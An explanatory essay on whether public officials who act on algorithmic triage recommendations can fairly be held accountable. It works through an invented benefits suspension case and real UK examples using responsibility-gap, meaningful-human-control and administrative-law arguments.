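# Holding a named official accountable for actions based on AI triage

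## How an automated triage result becomes an official's action

Public bodies in many countries use software to triage cases, which means sorting incoming cases by urgency, risk or type. Triage determines what attention each case gets, such as which benefit claims face a fraud check, which reports about a child lead to a visit, and which tax returns an inspector opens. Many systems also propose a disposition, which is an outcome such as closing a case, investigating it or refusing a claim. A recommendation is a priority or disposition that a system proposes to an official. The case handler, the official who deals with the individual case, then puts their name to the action. Some of these actions are consequential, meaning that they change a person's legal position or seriously affect their life, such as stopping a benefit, removing a child or deporting someone.

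In AI triage, the software supplies an input and a person decides. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, calls this mixed decision-making and considers it the most common use of algorithms in the public sector. When an action turns out to be wrong, there is therefore nearly always an official who made the decision, even if software did most of the sorting.

### An invented case

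Suppose a claimant, Mr Osei, receives a monthly means-tested benefit. He left a warehouse job in March and told the benefits department. His former employer files his last payroll return three months late and gives June as the month of payment. The department's system compares payroll returns with claimants' declared earnings and finds £1,140 for June that Mr Osei did not declare. It combines this gap with other facts about his claim into a risk score, which falls in the "high" band. The system then flags probable undeclared income and recommends suspending his payments.

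Ms Rowe, a benefits officer, is the case handler. Her screen shows the flag, the band, the £1,140 and the recommendation. It does not show when the employer filed the return, which she could find by opening the payroll record in another program. It also does not show that four out of ten high-band flags proved wrong in the department's own tests. She can approve the suspension or override the recommendation, for instance by asking Mr Osei for evidence first. She approves it without opening the payroll record. Her recorded approval, or sign-off, stops the payments that night, and Mr Osei, who never had any undeclared income, falls behind with his rent. Five weeks later he produces a letter from the employer, and the department restores the money.

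### From data to appeal

A real programme at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, put Child Benefit claims through much the same stages as Mr Osei's. In 2024 HMRC, which pays the benefit, began matching claims against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the UK for more than twelve weeks. The programme used data matching rather than a learned model.

Data can contain errors before any sorting starts. In Mr Osei's case, his employer made the mistake. In the HMRC case, the travel data recorded flights out of the UK but not flights back, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. One family received a letter two years after illness had prevented them from taking a trip to Portugal. Legislators also affect this stage, because they decide which data an agency may collect. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP),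 the main UK benefits ministry, gained powers in December 2025 to compel banks to help verify claimants' eligibility, as the Public Accounts Committee noted in *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

A case handler may notice an error in a record but be unable to correct it. This happened to border staff when the Home Office replaced an information system in October 2024. Users could not amend records themselves and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. In the first ten days, they sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the corrections, according to the Information Commissioner's Office in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The regulator concluded that inaccurate data had led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks.

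Next, someone has to set the test that produces a flag. In its 2024 pilot, HMRC checked each travel match against Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show whether a person is on a UK payroll, and dropped 12% of the matches as a result. It suspended payments to 3,656 claimants. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reported that 61% of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claim, against 50% for HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. HMRC removed the early PAYE check for the full rollout in August 2025. By October it had suspended payments for 23,794 claimants, and over 8,000 eligible people had lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC accepts that nobody carried out a formal risk assessment of such decisions. Removing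 the check changed how likely a flag was to be wrong before a case handler saw any of the claims.

Routing then determines which cases a person looks at. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a published record of a live tool, describes how a model scores requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. High-scoring requests go to a DWP employee, mixed with a control group. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years DWP staff turned down around 7,000 requests the model had rated high-risk. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool for immigration cases and the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also direct officials' attention.

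Routing can be uneven in ways that no single case reveals. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025), the model made more referrals for some age groups than for the comparison group, although those referrals were less often correct, and DWP decided to retrain it. An official cannot correct that imbalance by treating every referred request fairly, because the official sees only those requests.

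Somebody also chooses what the official sees there. DWP gives its employee no risk rating and does not disclose that the model made the referral. It says this guards against human bias, and it does at least prevent a high score from influencing how the official reads the file. But it also means the employee cannot tell a claimant why their request drew attention. Ms Rowe's department chose instead to show her a band and a proposed disposition, but it does not indicate how far she should trust them.

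The case handler decides whether to approve or override the triage result, although others set her caseload and the options on her screen. Her decision may also affect how the model is assessed and trained. DWP builds its model from the outcomes of past requests, and its fairness assessment counts a referral as correct when an official refused the payment. A wrongful refusal can therefore make the model look more accurate than it is. The refusal may also enter the data for the next round of training unless someone reverses it and amends the record.

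Policy usually determines how the action takes effect. HMRC at first suspended payments before asking claimants any questions. In an internal document, it justified this partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending payments. Under that rule, Mr Osei could have sent in his letter before losing any money, even with the same flag and the same officer.

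In the last stage, the person affected can challenge the official's action. HMRC sent most claimants in the first rollout longer and more complex letters and questionnaires than in the pilot, and it handled over 22,500 calls between August 2025 and February 2026. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. Someone refused an advance by DWP can appeal against the official's decision in the ordinary way, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model. Many appeals could therefore succeed without anyone examining a flaw in the model.

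### What the tools show and what they leave out

How much Ms Rowe could have noticed depends partly on the kind of triage tool she used. The simplest kind applies fixed rules. A rule might flag any claim on which payroll earnings exceed declared earnings by more than £200 in a month. HMRC's search for absences of over twelve weeks worked this way. A rule-based tool can show the official which condition the case met and with which figures, and an official who knows the rule can check it against the file. The tool does not show whether the figures are true, or account for circumstances that the rule's author did not foresee, such as a late payroll return.

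A statistical risk score is an estimate, learned from past cases, of how likely a case is to be of a certain type. The system flags the case when the estimate passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. The official may see a number, a band or, as at DWP, nothing at all. The score does not establish that this claimant did anything. DWP reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection, which sounds reassuring until one asks what the starting rate is. The share of flagged cases that are correct equals the rate under random selection multiplied by the improvement. If officials would refuse 5 in every 100 requests picked at random, a threefold improvement gives 15 in 100, and the other 85 flagged people made acceptable requests. (The 5 is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.)

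Some scores are harder to explain than others. Busuioc notes that a deep neural network may combine thousands of features with millions of weights, so that even its engineers cannot say which parts of the input mattered. Software that explains such a model after the fact only approximates it. Busuioc also cites work in which models with two or three features did as well as COMPAS, a reoffending score used in US courts that draws on 137. This weakens the usual argument for complex models, which is that they predict better. If the result carries over to benefits, a department could use a simpler model and show its case handlers the actual reasons for a score, with little loss of accuracy. It would have to test this on its own cases.

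Language models can summarise a file or draft a decision. Nevada's unemployment appeals tool drafts decisions. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that officials who question and refine a model's answers may reach better-informed and more traceable decisions. They cite research in which workers took on verifying or overriding a model's output. Their paper is mainly conceptual and does not settle whether a busy benefits office would work like that.

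A summary can leave out important details. A language model might condense Mr Osei's file to "The claimant had undeclared earnings of £1,140 in June", omitting the word "probable" and the filing date. It can also add a statement that has no basis in the file. Ms Rowe would see fluent prose that looks like a colleague's note, and the only sure way to check it is to read the file, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing. An agency can combine all these tools, using a rule to find the income gap, a score to rank it and a language model to write it up.

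### What it means to hold the official accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum and may face consequences. Much of the public administration literature now uses this definition. The forum is a person or body that can question the actor and pass judgement, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. The forum does not have to punish the actor, but without the possibility of consequences the actor is only supplying information.

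The process has three phases, which Busuioc applies to decisions made with AI. In the information phase, the forum learns what the actor did. For Ms Rowe's suspension, it would need the contents of her screen, the log of her actions and an explanation of how the system produced the flag. Outsiders often cannot get that explanation. DWP withholds the architecture, the datasets and the scale of use from its record of the Advances Model under an exemption in freedom of information law. Public bodies across the UK government had published 125 algorithm records by March 2026, and 11 of them mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026).

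In the explanation phase, the forum asks for reasons and tests them. Busuioc argues that the forum must examine both how the system reached its output and how that output affected the human decision. Ms Rowe can say why she accepted the flag and did not open the payroll record, but the explanation of the score has to come from the people who built and configured the system. A DWP employee who does not know that a model made the referral could explain a refusal fully and honestly without mentioning why the claimant came under suspicion.

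In the consequences phase, an official may face answerability, discipline or liability, which differ in who imposes them and on what grounds. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision, whether or not the official was at fault, and it may be the only consequence when a forum has no power to punish. Employers or professional bodies impose discipline. Courts decide liability, which exposes the official to a legal sanction or to paying compensation.

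| Form | Who imposes it | Usual ground | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Managers, ombudsmen, auditors, parliamentary committees | Holding the office or making the decision | Criticism, an apology, pressure to correct the decision |
| Discipline | The employer; for some professions, also a disciplinary tribunal | Breach of a standard of conduct or competence | Warning, dismissal, loss of the right to practise |
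| Civil liability | A civil or administrative court | A legal wrong, usually one that caused loss | Compensation |
| Criminal liability | A criminal court, after a prosecution | An offence, in most cases with a guilty state of mind | Fine or imprisonment |

These forms need not fall on the same person. After the Child Benefit suspensions, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, apologised when MPs called the approach "cavalier", according to BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. He also wrote to the Treasury Committee after the auditors had reported (Marks, 2026). The Information Commissioner reprimanded the Home Office as a body over the border records. Bovens describes both patterns. In hierarchical accountability, the head of the organisation answers to the outside world and then questions subordinates internally, while in corporate accountability the organisation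 itself is the actor. When Bovens wrote, however, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal law, so prosecutors could charge only individuals.

Bovens also describes individual accountability, under which a forum judges each official by what that official contributed. He considers this the most morally adequate approach, but it is the hardest to carry out, because outsiders struggle to establish who did what in a large organisation. He calls this the problem of many hands. Ms Rowe gave her approval without opening the record. Her employer provided a screen without error rates and set a policy of suspending first, and Mr Osei's former employer supplied the false date.

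Busuioc argues that individual decision-makers remain responsible for outcomes and must understand in broad terms how a system works and fails if they rely on it. Managers, in turn, must buy tools that make this understanding possible. But Busuioc also warns that an opaque system can turn the human reviewer into a "hollow check". These positions are hard to reconcile fully when managers have not bought such tools, because the reviewer then has a duty to understand the system without the means to do so. That leaves open whether answerability, discipline, civil liability or criminal liability can fairly and lawfully fall on the officer who signed.

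## When a person can be held responsible for a decision a system proposed

Ms Rowe could answer the charge that she wrongly suspended Mr Osei's benefit with a short argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have known the relevant facts and could have controlled what happened.
2. An official who receives an opaque recommendation, meaning one whose grounds they cannot see, often lacks the knowledge, the control or both.
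3. Such an official is therefore often not to blame for acting on it.

The first premise is familiar in moral philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza for a version in which a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. In a public office, a person also needs authority and time to make that choice. An official cannot reject a recommendation if the rules or the software allow only approval, and cannot find out the facts without time. Officials can have more or less knowledge, control, authority and time, and can be more or less to blame.

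### What the official has to know

The first premise covers what a person could have known, not only what they did know. Someone who signs a contract without reading it cannot plead ignorance of its terms, because they chose not to find out. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, similarly describes Fischer and Ravizza's theory as counting both the reasons a person was aware of and those they reasonably should have been aware of. Ms Rowe did not know that the employer had filed its payroll return late, but her ignorance was partly her own doing, because she knew that the flag was labelled only "probable", that a suspension would stop the income of someone on a means-tested benefit, and that she could open the payroll record in another program.

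An official's ignorance seems to be a fault only when the official had some sign that there was something to look for and a practical way of looking. Without this limit, officials would be at fault for every fact they failed to discover.

The system's opacity matters less here than the second premise suggests. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) distinguishes understanding how a system works from evaluating what it does. If a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, a person can read the documents and see whether it picked the right ones without knowing how it chose them. The suspension depended on whether Mr Osei had earned £1,140 in June, and Ms Rowe could likewise have investigated that without understanding the model.

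Schmitz and Bryson go further and hold that functional evaluation is always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can read both the legislation it works from and the results it produces. This claim seems too strong for predictions. If a score indicates that a child is likely to come to harm, no document in the file can confirm or refute it on the day of the decision. Nor can a case handler with one file compare thousands of scores with what later happened, as an agency can. The opacity excuse is therefore stronger for an official who receives a prediction than for one who receives a claim about past earnings.

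The agency's test results seem to help with responsibility in triage, although Matthias doubts that statistics can. He remarks that if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors. Ms Rowe could not have told from the department's error rate of four in ten whether Mr Osei's flag was wrong, but the rate would have given her a strong reason to check. An official who has such a figure and approves without looking is more careless than one who has never seen it.

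### Control, authority and time

An official can take part in a decision without having the kind of control over it that blame requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from autonomous weapons, explains why. A person may influence one part of a process when other parts matter more morally. They may have too little information or too few options, for example if their whole task is to press a button when a light comes on. They may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or to understand what the system can do.

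Ms Rowe controlled whether the payments stopped that night. She had no say over the threshold for a high-band flag, the contents of her screen or the policy of suspending first. She still had partial control, because Mr Osei would have kept his income if she had asked him for evidence.

People can also exercise control earlier. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel controls nothing at the moment of the crash, but may be to blame for setting out exhausted. Similarly, an official with no time to check files may be to blame for accepting work they knew nobody could do properly. Matthias describes a similar principle for machines in general, in which an operator who starts a machine according to the manufacturer's specification accepts responsibility for the results.

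He ties this acceptance to the operating manual, however, which transfers control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do in normal use. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a person who burns their house down with one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Ms Rowe's department gave her nothing comparable to a manual. It did not tell her how often the flags were wrong, so she could not knowingly accept the risk.

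If she had known that the work did not allow for proper checks, she could reasonably have told a manager, preferably in writing. Refusing the work might have cost her the job, and a colleague would then have approved the same files. The objection from earlier control therefore seems to show only that she was at fault for keeping quiet about a process she knew was unsafe, which is a smaller fault than being to blame for each wrongful suspension. That fault is more serious when the harm is greater, and we may expect an official to risk more when the decisions remove children from their parents than when they delay a small refund.

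### Owing an explanation without being at fault

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion concerns only blame. Kozlovski uses an invented personnel executive called Herbert to separate three meanings of responsibility. Herbert interviews and ranks the applicants for a job and signs off on the choice. April, whom he rejects, complains of ethnic discrimination, and a panel finds him responsible. The panel might mean that he deserves a sanction, that he is the person in a position to explain the rejection, or that the rejection reveals his values.

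In a second version, Herbert rejects April because an accredited hiring system recommended it, and the recommendation came from a bias against Black women. If he had no reason to doubt the accreditation, a sanction would be hard to justify. The rejection may also reveal little about his values. But he still rejected April, and she can fairly ask him why.

His answer would explain little, since he can only say that he followed the system. An official can owe an explanation but be unable to give a complete one. Ms Rowe would be in this position if Mr Osei asked about his score.

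An official has power over other people's income, so having to explain how they used it is a reasonable condition of the post, even if they did nothing wrong. This duty may seem unfair in that case, but it is a much lighter burden than punishment. However, a public demand for an explanation can turn into an accusation before anyone has established what the official could have known.

### Harms with no culprit, and culprits with little control

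Matthias writes about harms for which nobody meets the conditions of blame. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. He argues that the more a machine learns in use, the more control passes from its programmer to its surroundings. If nobody has enough control, blaming anyone is unjust, and society faces a responsibility gap.

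Benefits triage differs from the lift in two ways. First, the model that produces the risk scores need not learn while officials are using it. The agency can train it, keep it fixed until the next retraining, and test it before anyone relies on it. Second, there is an official between the output and the harm. Matthias considers such a safeguard in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects having a human expert verify each diagnosis because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every one.

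Triage can save a great deal of work even when an official reviews every case the model selects. If a model picks 500 claims out of 50,000, an official can spend ten minutes on each of the 500 and most of the saving remains. The safeguard fails if the agency also cuts the time for those reviews. Matthias counts supervision that is impossible for economic reasons among the sources of the responsibility gap. But someone decides a department's staffing budget, and if that person knew what a shortage would do to the checks, they may be to blame for the harm.

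Kozlovski notes that philosophers dispute whether responsibility gaps exist. Schmitz and Bryson accept that officials can lose track of responsibility, but attribute this to how people choose to design the software and the institution. They call a responsibility gap an "ethics sink" when people fail to notice it because they treat the software as if it could bear responsibility. They argue that software cannot do so because punishment works only on someone with a lasting aversion to it, and a developer or operator can delete whatever makes a program respond to penalties.

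Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite error, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. A worker had left another valve closed after a test, which blocked the backup supply. No indicator in the control room showed that second valve's position. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, whose reading misled them, and they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. News coverage focused on human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough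 to have kept the incident minor "except for human failures", although it also found systemic problems.

Her second case is the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

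Elish accepts that the plant's staff made the accident worse and that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. She is writing about how the public and the press assign blame, not about legal liability. Describing Ms Rowe as a moral crumple zone would therefore not clear her, but it would be a reason to look at the department's choices before deciding how much of the blame is hers.

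Operators do not always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press attributed these to the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators absorb the blame for a system's failure, to form soon after a highly publicised accident.

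Errors in benefits cases tend to emerge slowly and in large numbers, which may be one reason MPs directed their criticism over Child Benefit at HMRC and its chief executive. A child's death after an official decides to close a case would be more like the Air France crash. Case handlers in child protection may therefore be more exposed to misplaced blame than benefits officers.

In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, an opinion piece about hiring software, Montgomery (2026) adds that an institution can claim either that the system acted alone or that a person made the decision, depending on which account does it less harm. She calls the reviewer's position "agency without authority", because the reviewer is close enough to the decision to take the blame but too constrained to prevent it. This is her interpretation of a few disputes, but it suggests a simple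 test of fairness, which is whether an agency would also have credited the reviewer with the decision if it had turned out well.

### Several people at fault, or one who can answer

The problem of many hands, which Bovens raises, arises even without software. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes it as the difficulty of ascribing moral responsibility to any one of the many officials behind a decision. The usual responses place responsibility on the top of the hierarchy or on the whole group, and Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. The first would mean blaming the head of Ms Rowe's department whatever that person knew or did, and the second would mean blaming colleagues who had nothing to do with the suspension.

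Thompson prefers personal responsibility, which depends on whether a person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted freely and knowingly. Compulsion and ignorance can excuse a person, but being one of many contributors does not. Several people may therefore be to blame for the same suspension, and the fault of one does not excuse another. An analyst may have known the error rate and told nobody, a manager may have decided to leave it off the screen, and Ms Rowe did not open the payroll record. Unlike Matthias's gap, in which nobody deserves blame, the problem of many hands is that it may be hard to establish how much blame each person deserves.

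The practical objection to this approach is Bovens's point that large organisations are hard to see into. Santoro (2026) raises another in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* He argues that discretion is moving from the people who review outputs to those who choose a system's objectives, data and trade-offs. A reviewer at the end of the chain then deals with effects rather than causes, and no single official can fully explain the result. His main illustration is a hypothetical city platform that sets its own intermediate goals. Most of what happened to Mr Osei was simpler, because somebody chose the threshold and somebody designed the screen, and a department with decent records could identify them.

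Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach the problem before any harm occurs. They ask how to design a system so that people stay in control of it and responsible for it, and they propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

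Kozlovski explains that "system" here includes the people and institutions around the software, so tracking depends on them too. The software did not respond to the late filing date, which was plainly relevant, but the department's whole process would have responded if Ms Rowe had opened the record. A human check can repair a failure of tracking, as long as the official has the time and authority to carry it out.

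Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Ms Rowe may have accepted that the suspension was her responsibility, but she did not know how unreliable the flags were. The analysts who ran the tests knew, but may never have thought of the suspensions as their concern. If so, nobody met both requirements, and the department could not fix this by declaring Ms Rowe responsible. Kozlovski makes the same point about the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Arbitrarily naming the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy tracing, because the person needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act on that responsibility.

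Kozlovski's main criticism is that moral reasons do not always favour one course of action. An official has reasons to protect public money and reasons to keep a claimant's income going, and two careful officials might weigh them differently. Even if a system identifies all of these reasons, they may not determine the choice. If it recommends suspension anyway, somebody's preference has decided the matter, perhaps without discussion. An official who chooses either reasonable option after weighing the case is not at fault, though the claimant may still ask for the reasons.

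He also notes that the framework deliberately leaves open how well the responsible person must understand the system. This makes the framework adaptable, but less useful for judging a particular official. A sensible minimum for a benefits officer would be to know what a flag indicates, how often such flags are wrong and how to check one.

### Officials without discretion

Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy must assign all responsibility for its actions to human beings. Its democratic legitimacy depends on lines of responsibility that lead back to elected representatives. Those lines work because people respond to reward and punishment, which software does not reliably do. The people held responsible must have real discretion as well as an aversion to punishment. An official in a moral crumple zone is averse to punishment but lacks that discretion. They add that nobody can legitimately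 receive credit or blame for an output unless a human can verify it as right or wrong, at least within a range of certainty set in advance.

If the case handler has no discretion, the agency has to look higher up for someone who could have decided otherwise. Schmitz and Bryson connect this with a traditional bargain in public service, in which civil servants accept limits on their freedom to act and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. A department that takes away Ms Rowe's discretion and still blames her for the result breaks that bargain.

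Two difficulties remain. Officials rarely lack all discretion, and Schmitz and Bryson themselves value officials who question instructions or blow the whistle. An official who cannot reject a recommendation can usually still report that it looks wrong, so the bargain should not protect someone who recognises an injustice and stays silent.

The second, more basic difficulty is that an agency can decide in advance who will answer for a system, and give that person the power to change or stop it, but cannot decide that they will deserve blame. If they tested the system properly and an error occurred that nobody could have foreseen, there would be someone to explain it but nobody at fault. This part of Matthias's gap remains. It seems tolerable if the agency compensates the claimant, and Matthias observes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxation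 and insurance.

### The benefits case with one condition changed

Suppose that in Mr Osei's case Ms Rowe has ten minutes for each file, needs two to open the payroll record, and can ask a claimant for evidence instead of suspending payments (the times are invented). She then owes an explanation and bears some blame, because she stopped a person's income without a two-minute check that she had time to make. The blame is moderate because the department showed her a firm recommendation and withheld the error rate. These are moral judgments, and a court would apply its own tests.

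In a seven-hour day, Ms Rowe could handle 42 files at ten minutes each, or 630 at forty seconds. The department would need fifteen officers to give all 630 files ten minutes each, so her lack of time results from a staffing decision. She is not to blame for leaving the payroll record unopened, but she still owes an explanation, and she could truthfully say that she had no time to look.

Whoever set the forty-second limit has to justify it, but the lack of time did not force her to approve. If asking for evidence takes one click, as approving does, she could have asked, which does less damage when the flag is wrong. She is slightly to blame for not asking, but only if the department really left her that choice. If managers reprimand officers who often ask for evidence, she did not really have that choice, and that blame disappears too.

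In this version of the case, Ms Rowe has her full ten minutes, but she cannot reject the suspension because the screen offers only an "approve" button. The suspension is no longer meaningfully her decision. She can be expected to explain her own conduct, including what she saw and whether she reported any concern, but the person who removed the option to reject must justify the suspension. She is not to blame for the lost income.

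Perhaps she would have approved anyway. That might reflect badly on her values as an official, which is one sense of responsibility, but her attitude made no difference to Mr Osei. If, however, she opens the record, sees the late filing date and tells nobody, she is to blame for her silence, and more so if a report could have stopped the suspension.

**A relevant document hidden by the tool.** Suppose the tool assembles a case file that omits the filing date and Mr Osei's message in March about leaving his job. Nothing on the screen suggests a gap, and Ms Rowe has no other program to consult. She must explain what she did with the file she had, and the people who designed or configured the tool must explain the omission. She is not to blame, because she had no sign that anything was missing and no way to find it. She is in a similar position to the Three Mile Island operators, who had no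 indicator for the closed valve.

This excuse lasts only until Ms Rowe has a reason to doubt the file. Mr Osei gives her one when he telephones to say that he left the job in March. If she dismisses the call because the screen shows no such message, she is to blame for the weeks he then goes without income.

**Known past errors.** In the last version, Ms Rowe still has her ten minutes, her power to override and access to the payroll record. She has also attended a briefing where an analyst reported that four out of ten high-band flags were wrong. If she approves ten such flags without checking, she should expect to suspend about four people wrongly. She owes a fuller explanation than before, because she must say why she disregarded the warning. She is clearly to blame, more so than in the original case.

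Her managers heard the same figure. If they left the screen and the suspend-first policy unchanged, they are also to blame, and for many more suspensions than she is. Her own blame depends on whether she could act on the warning. If she had only forty seconds and an "approve" button, knowing the error rate would have obliged her to object but would not have enabled her to protect Mr Osei that night.

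## Who has the legal authority to decide

If Mr Osei challenged the suspension of his benefit in court, the judge would start with Ms Rowe's legal authority rather than whether she had been careless. A public body can do only what the law allows, so the judge would ask who held the power to suspend a benefit, how Ms Rowe had acquired it, and whether she had really used it. The judge could find the suspension unlawful on any of these points, even if Mr Osei did have undeclared income.

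### How a statutory power reaches a case handler

Statutes normally give a power to an office, such as a minister, a commissioner or the head of an agency, and rarely mention case handlers. Whoever holds the office may use the power. Australian tax law, for example, lets "the Commissioner" remit (cancel) interest on late tax, but no single person could deal with every taxpayer who asks.

One solution is delegation, in which one office-holder lawfully gives another the power to decide. The statute generally has to permit this. The first office-holder then lists the posts that may use the power and any limits on it, such as a maximum sum. A delegate makes the decision in their own right, and a court can set it aside if it exceeds those limits.

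Another solution is the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English Court of Appeal case about the wartime requisition of a factory. The court held that officials may act in the name of their department's minister, because ministers have far too many functions to perform in person. In law the official's decision is the minister's own, not an exercise of transferred power, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The principle does not apply where a statute requires the minister to decide personally.

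Although Ms Rowe's name is on the suspension, the decision may therefore not have been hers. It was hers if she is a delegate, but the minister's if she acts under the Carltona principle, even though the minister has never heard of Mr Osei.

An agency can combine the two methods by delegating a power to one official and letting another use it in that official's name. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Commissioner had delegated the power over interest to a Deputy Commissioner, and Mr Celantano, an Australian Taxation Office officer in Hobart, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He thought that a more senior officer had to approve any remission above A$75,000, but he could lawfully have cancelled the whole A$335,000 at stake. Officials may hold more authority than they realise, which matters when a manager or what they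 see on a screen leads them to think they have none.

### Whether a system can hold the power

Neither method fits software well. A program holds no office, so it cannot be an ordinary delegate. The Carltona principle assumes responsible officials whom a minister's department can instruct and discipline. A minister who answers for thousands of unknown officials could arguably answer for a program too. That argument seems persuasive when the program only adds up payments, but much less so when a statute requires somebody to be satisfied of a fact or to weigh a person's circumstances.

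Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, states in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The office also counts recommendations, summaries and data matching as automated decision-making, but does not require express authority for them. On this view, Ms Rowe's department could probably introduce its tool without new legislation, provided that she makes the decision. If she only passes on what the system proposes, the department is in substance letting the system decide without the required authority.

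Triage makes this harder to apply. OPC lists whether to begin an investigation as an example of a decision that involves judgement, but a risk score can largely settle that before anyone opens a file. If a statute gives an official discretion over whom to investigate, an agency that leaves the choice to a score may have automated a discretionary decision, even if an official signs every action that follows. If the agency is only allocating its staff's time, a court might treat the sorting as preparation. The answer depends on the statute, and the agency has to examine the triage step as well as the final action to find it.

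### Acting under dictation and fettering discretion

A decision can be unlawful even when the official who signs it has the authority to make it. One ground is acting under dictation, where an official who has a discretion lets someone with no power to direct them decide how to use it. Another is fettering discretion, where an official follows a rule or policy so rigidly that the facts of an individual case cannot change the outcome. Neither ground applies where the law leaves nothing to decide. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, give the example of a benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A person or a computer can settle eligibility by looking up the name.

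If Ms Rowe always follows the system's recommendation because she believes it is binding, her position resembles dictation, although that doctrine developed for instructions from people. If she follows it because she has a private rule of suspending every claimant in the high band, she is fettering her discretion. If her managers made that rule and reprimand officers who depart from it, the suspension is just as unlawful, but the fault is mainly theirs.

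Always agreeing is not unlawful in itself, because an officer who examines fifty sound recommendations and approves them all has exercised her discretion in each case. The pattern is more suspicious when the agency knows that many recommendations are wrong. At the error rate in Ms Rowe's department, an officer who approves a hundred high-band flags in a row has probably approved about forty mistaken ones. A court might infer that she was not considering each case, though less readily if nothing in the files could have revealed the mistakes. Mr Osei would also have to show that the officer failed to consider his case, and the department holds the records.

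Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, draws on the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng to argue that the rule against fettering lets people in the UK and Australia challenge officials who rely too heavily on technology. The United States has no such doctrine. If a challenge succeeds, the court normally sets the decision aside and the agency decides again, perhaps with the same result. Ms Rowe does not have to pay Mr Osei anything merely because she fettered her discretion, since personal liability depends on other rules.

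### The one who decides must hear

A different rule in American law bears on the same problem. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence and arguments. Subordinates could still collect, sift and analyse the evidence.

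By analogy, software could sort and summarise a file as long as the official weighs what is in it. The statute in *Morgan* required a full hearing, so the case is a better guide to a benefits appeal than to an initial suspension. The rule is also hard to enforce. When the same dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary about how he had reached his decision.

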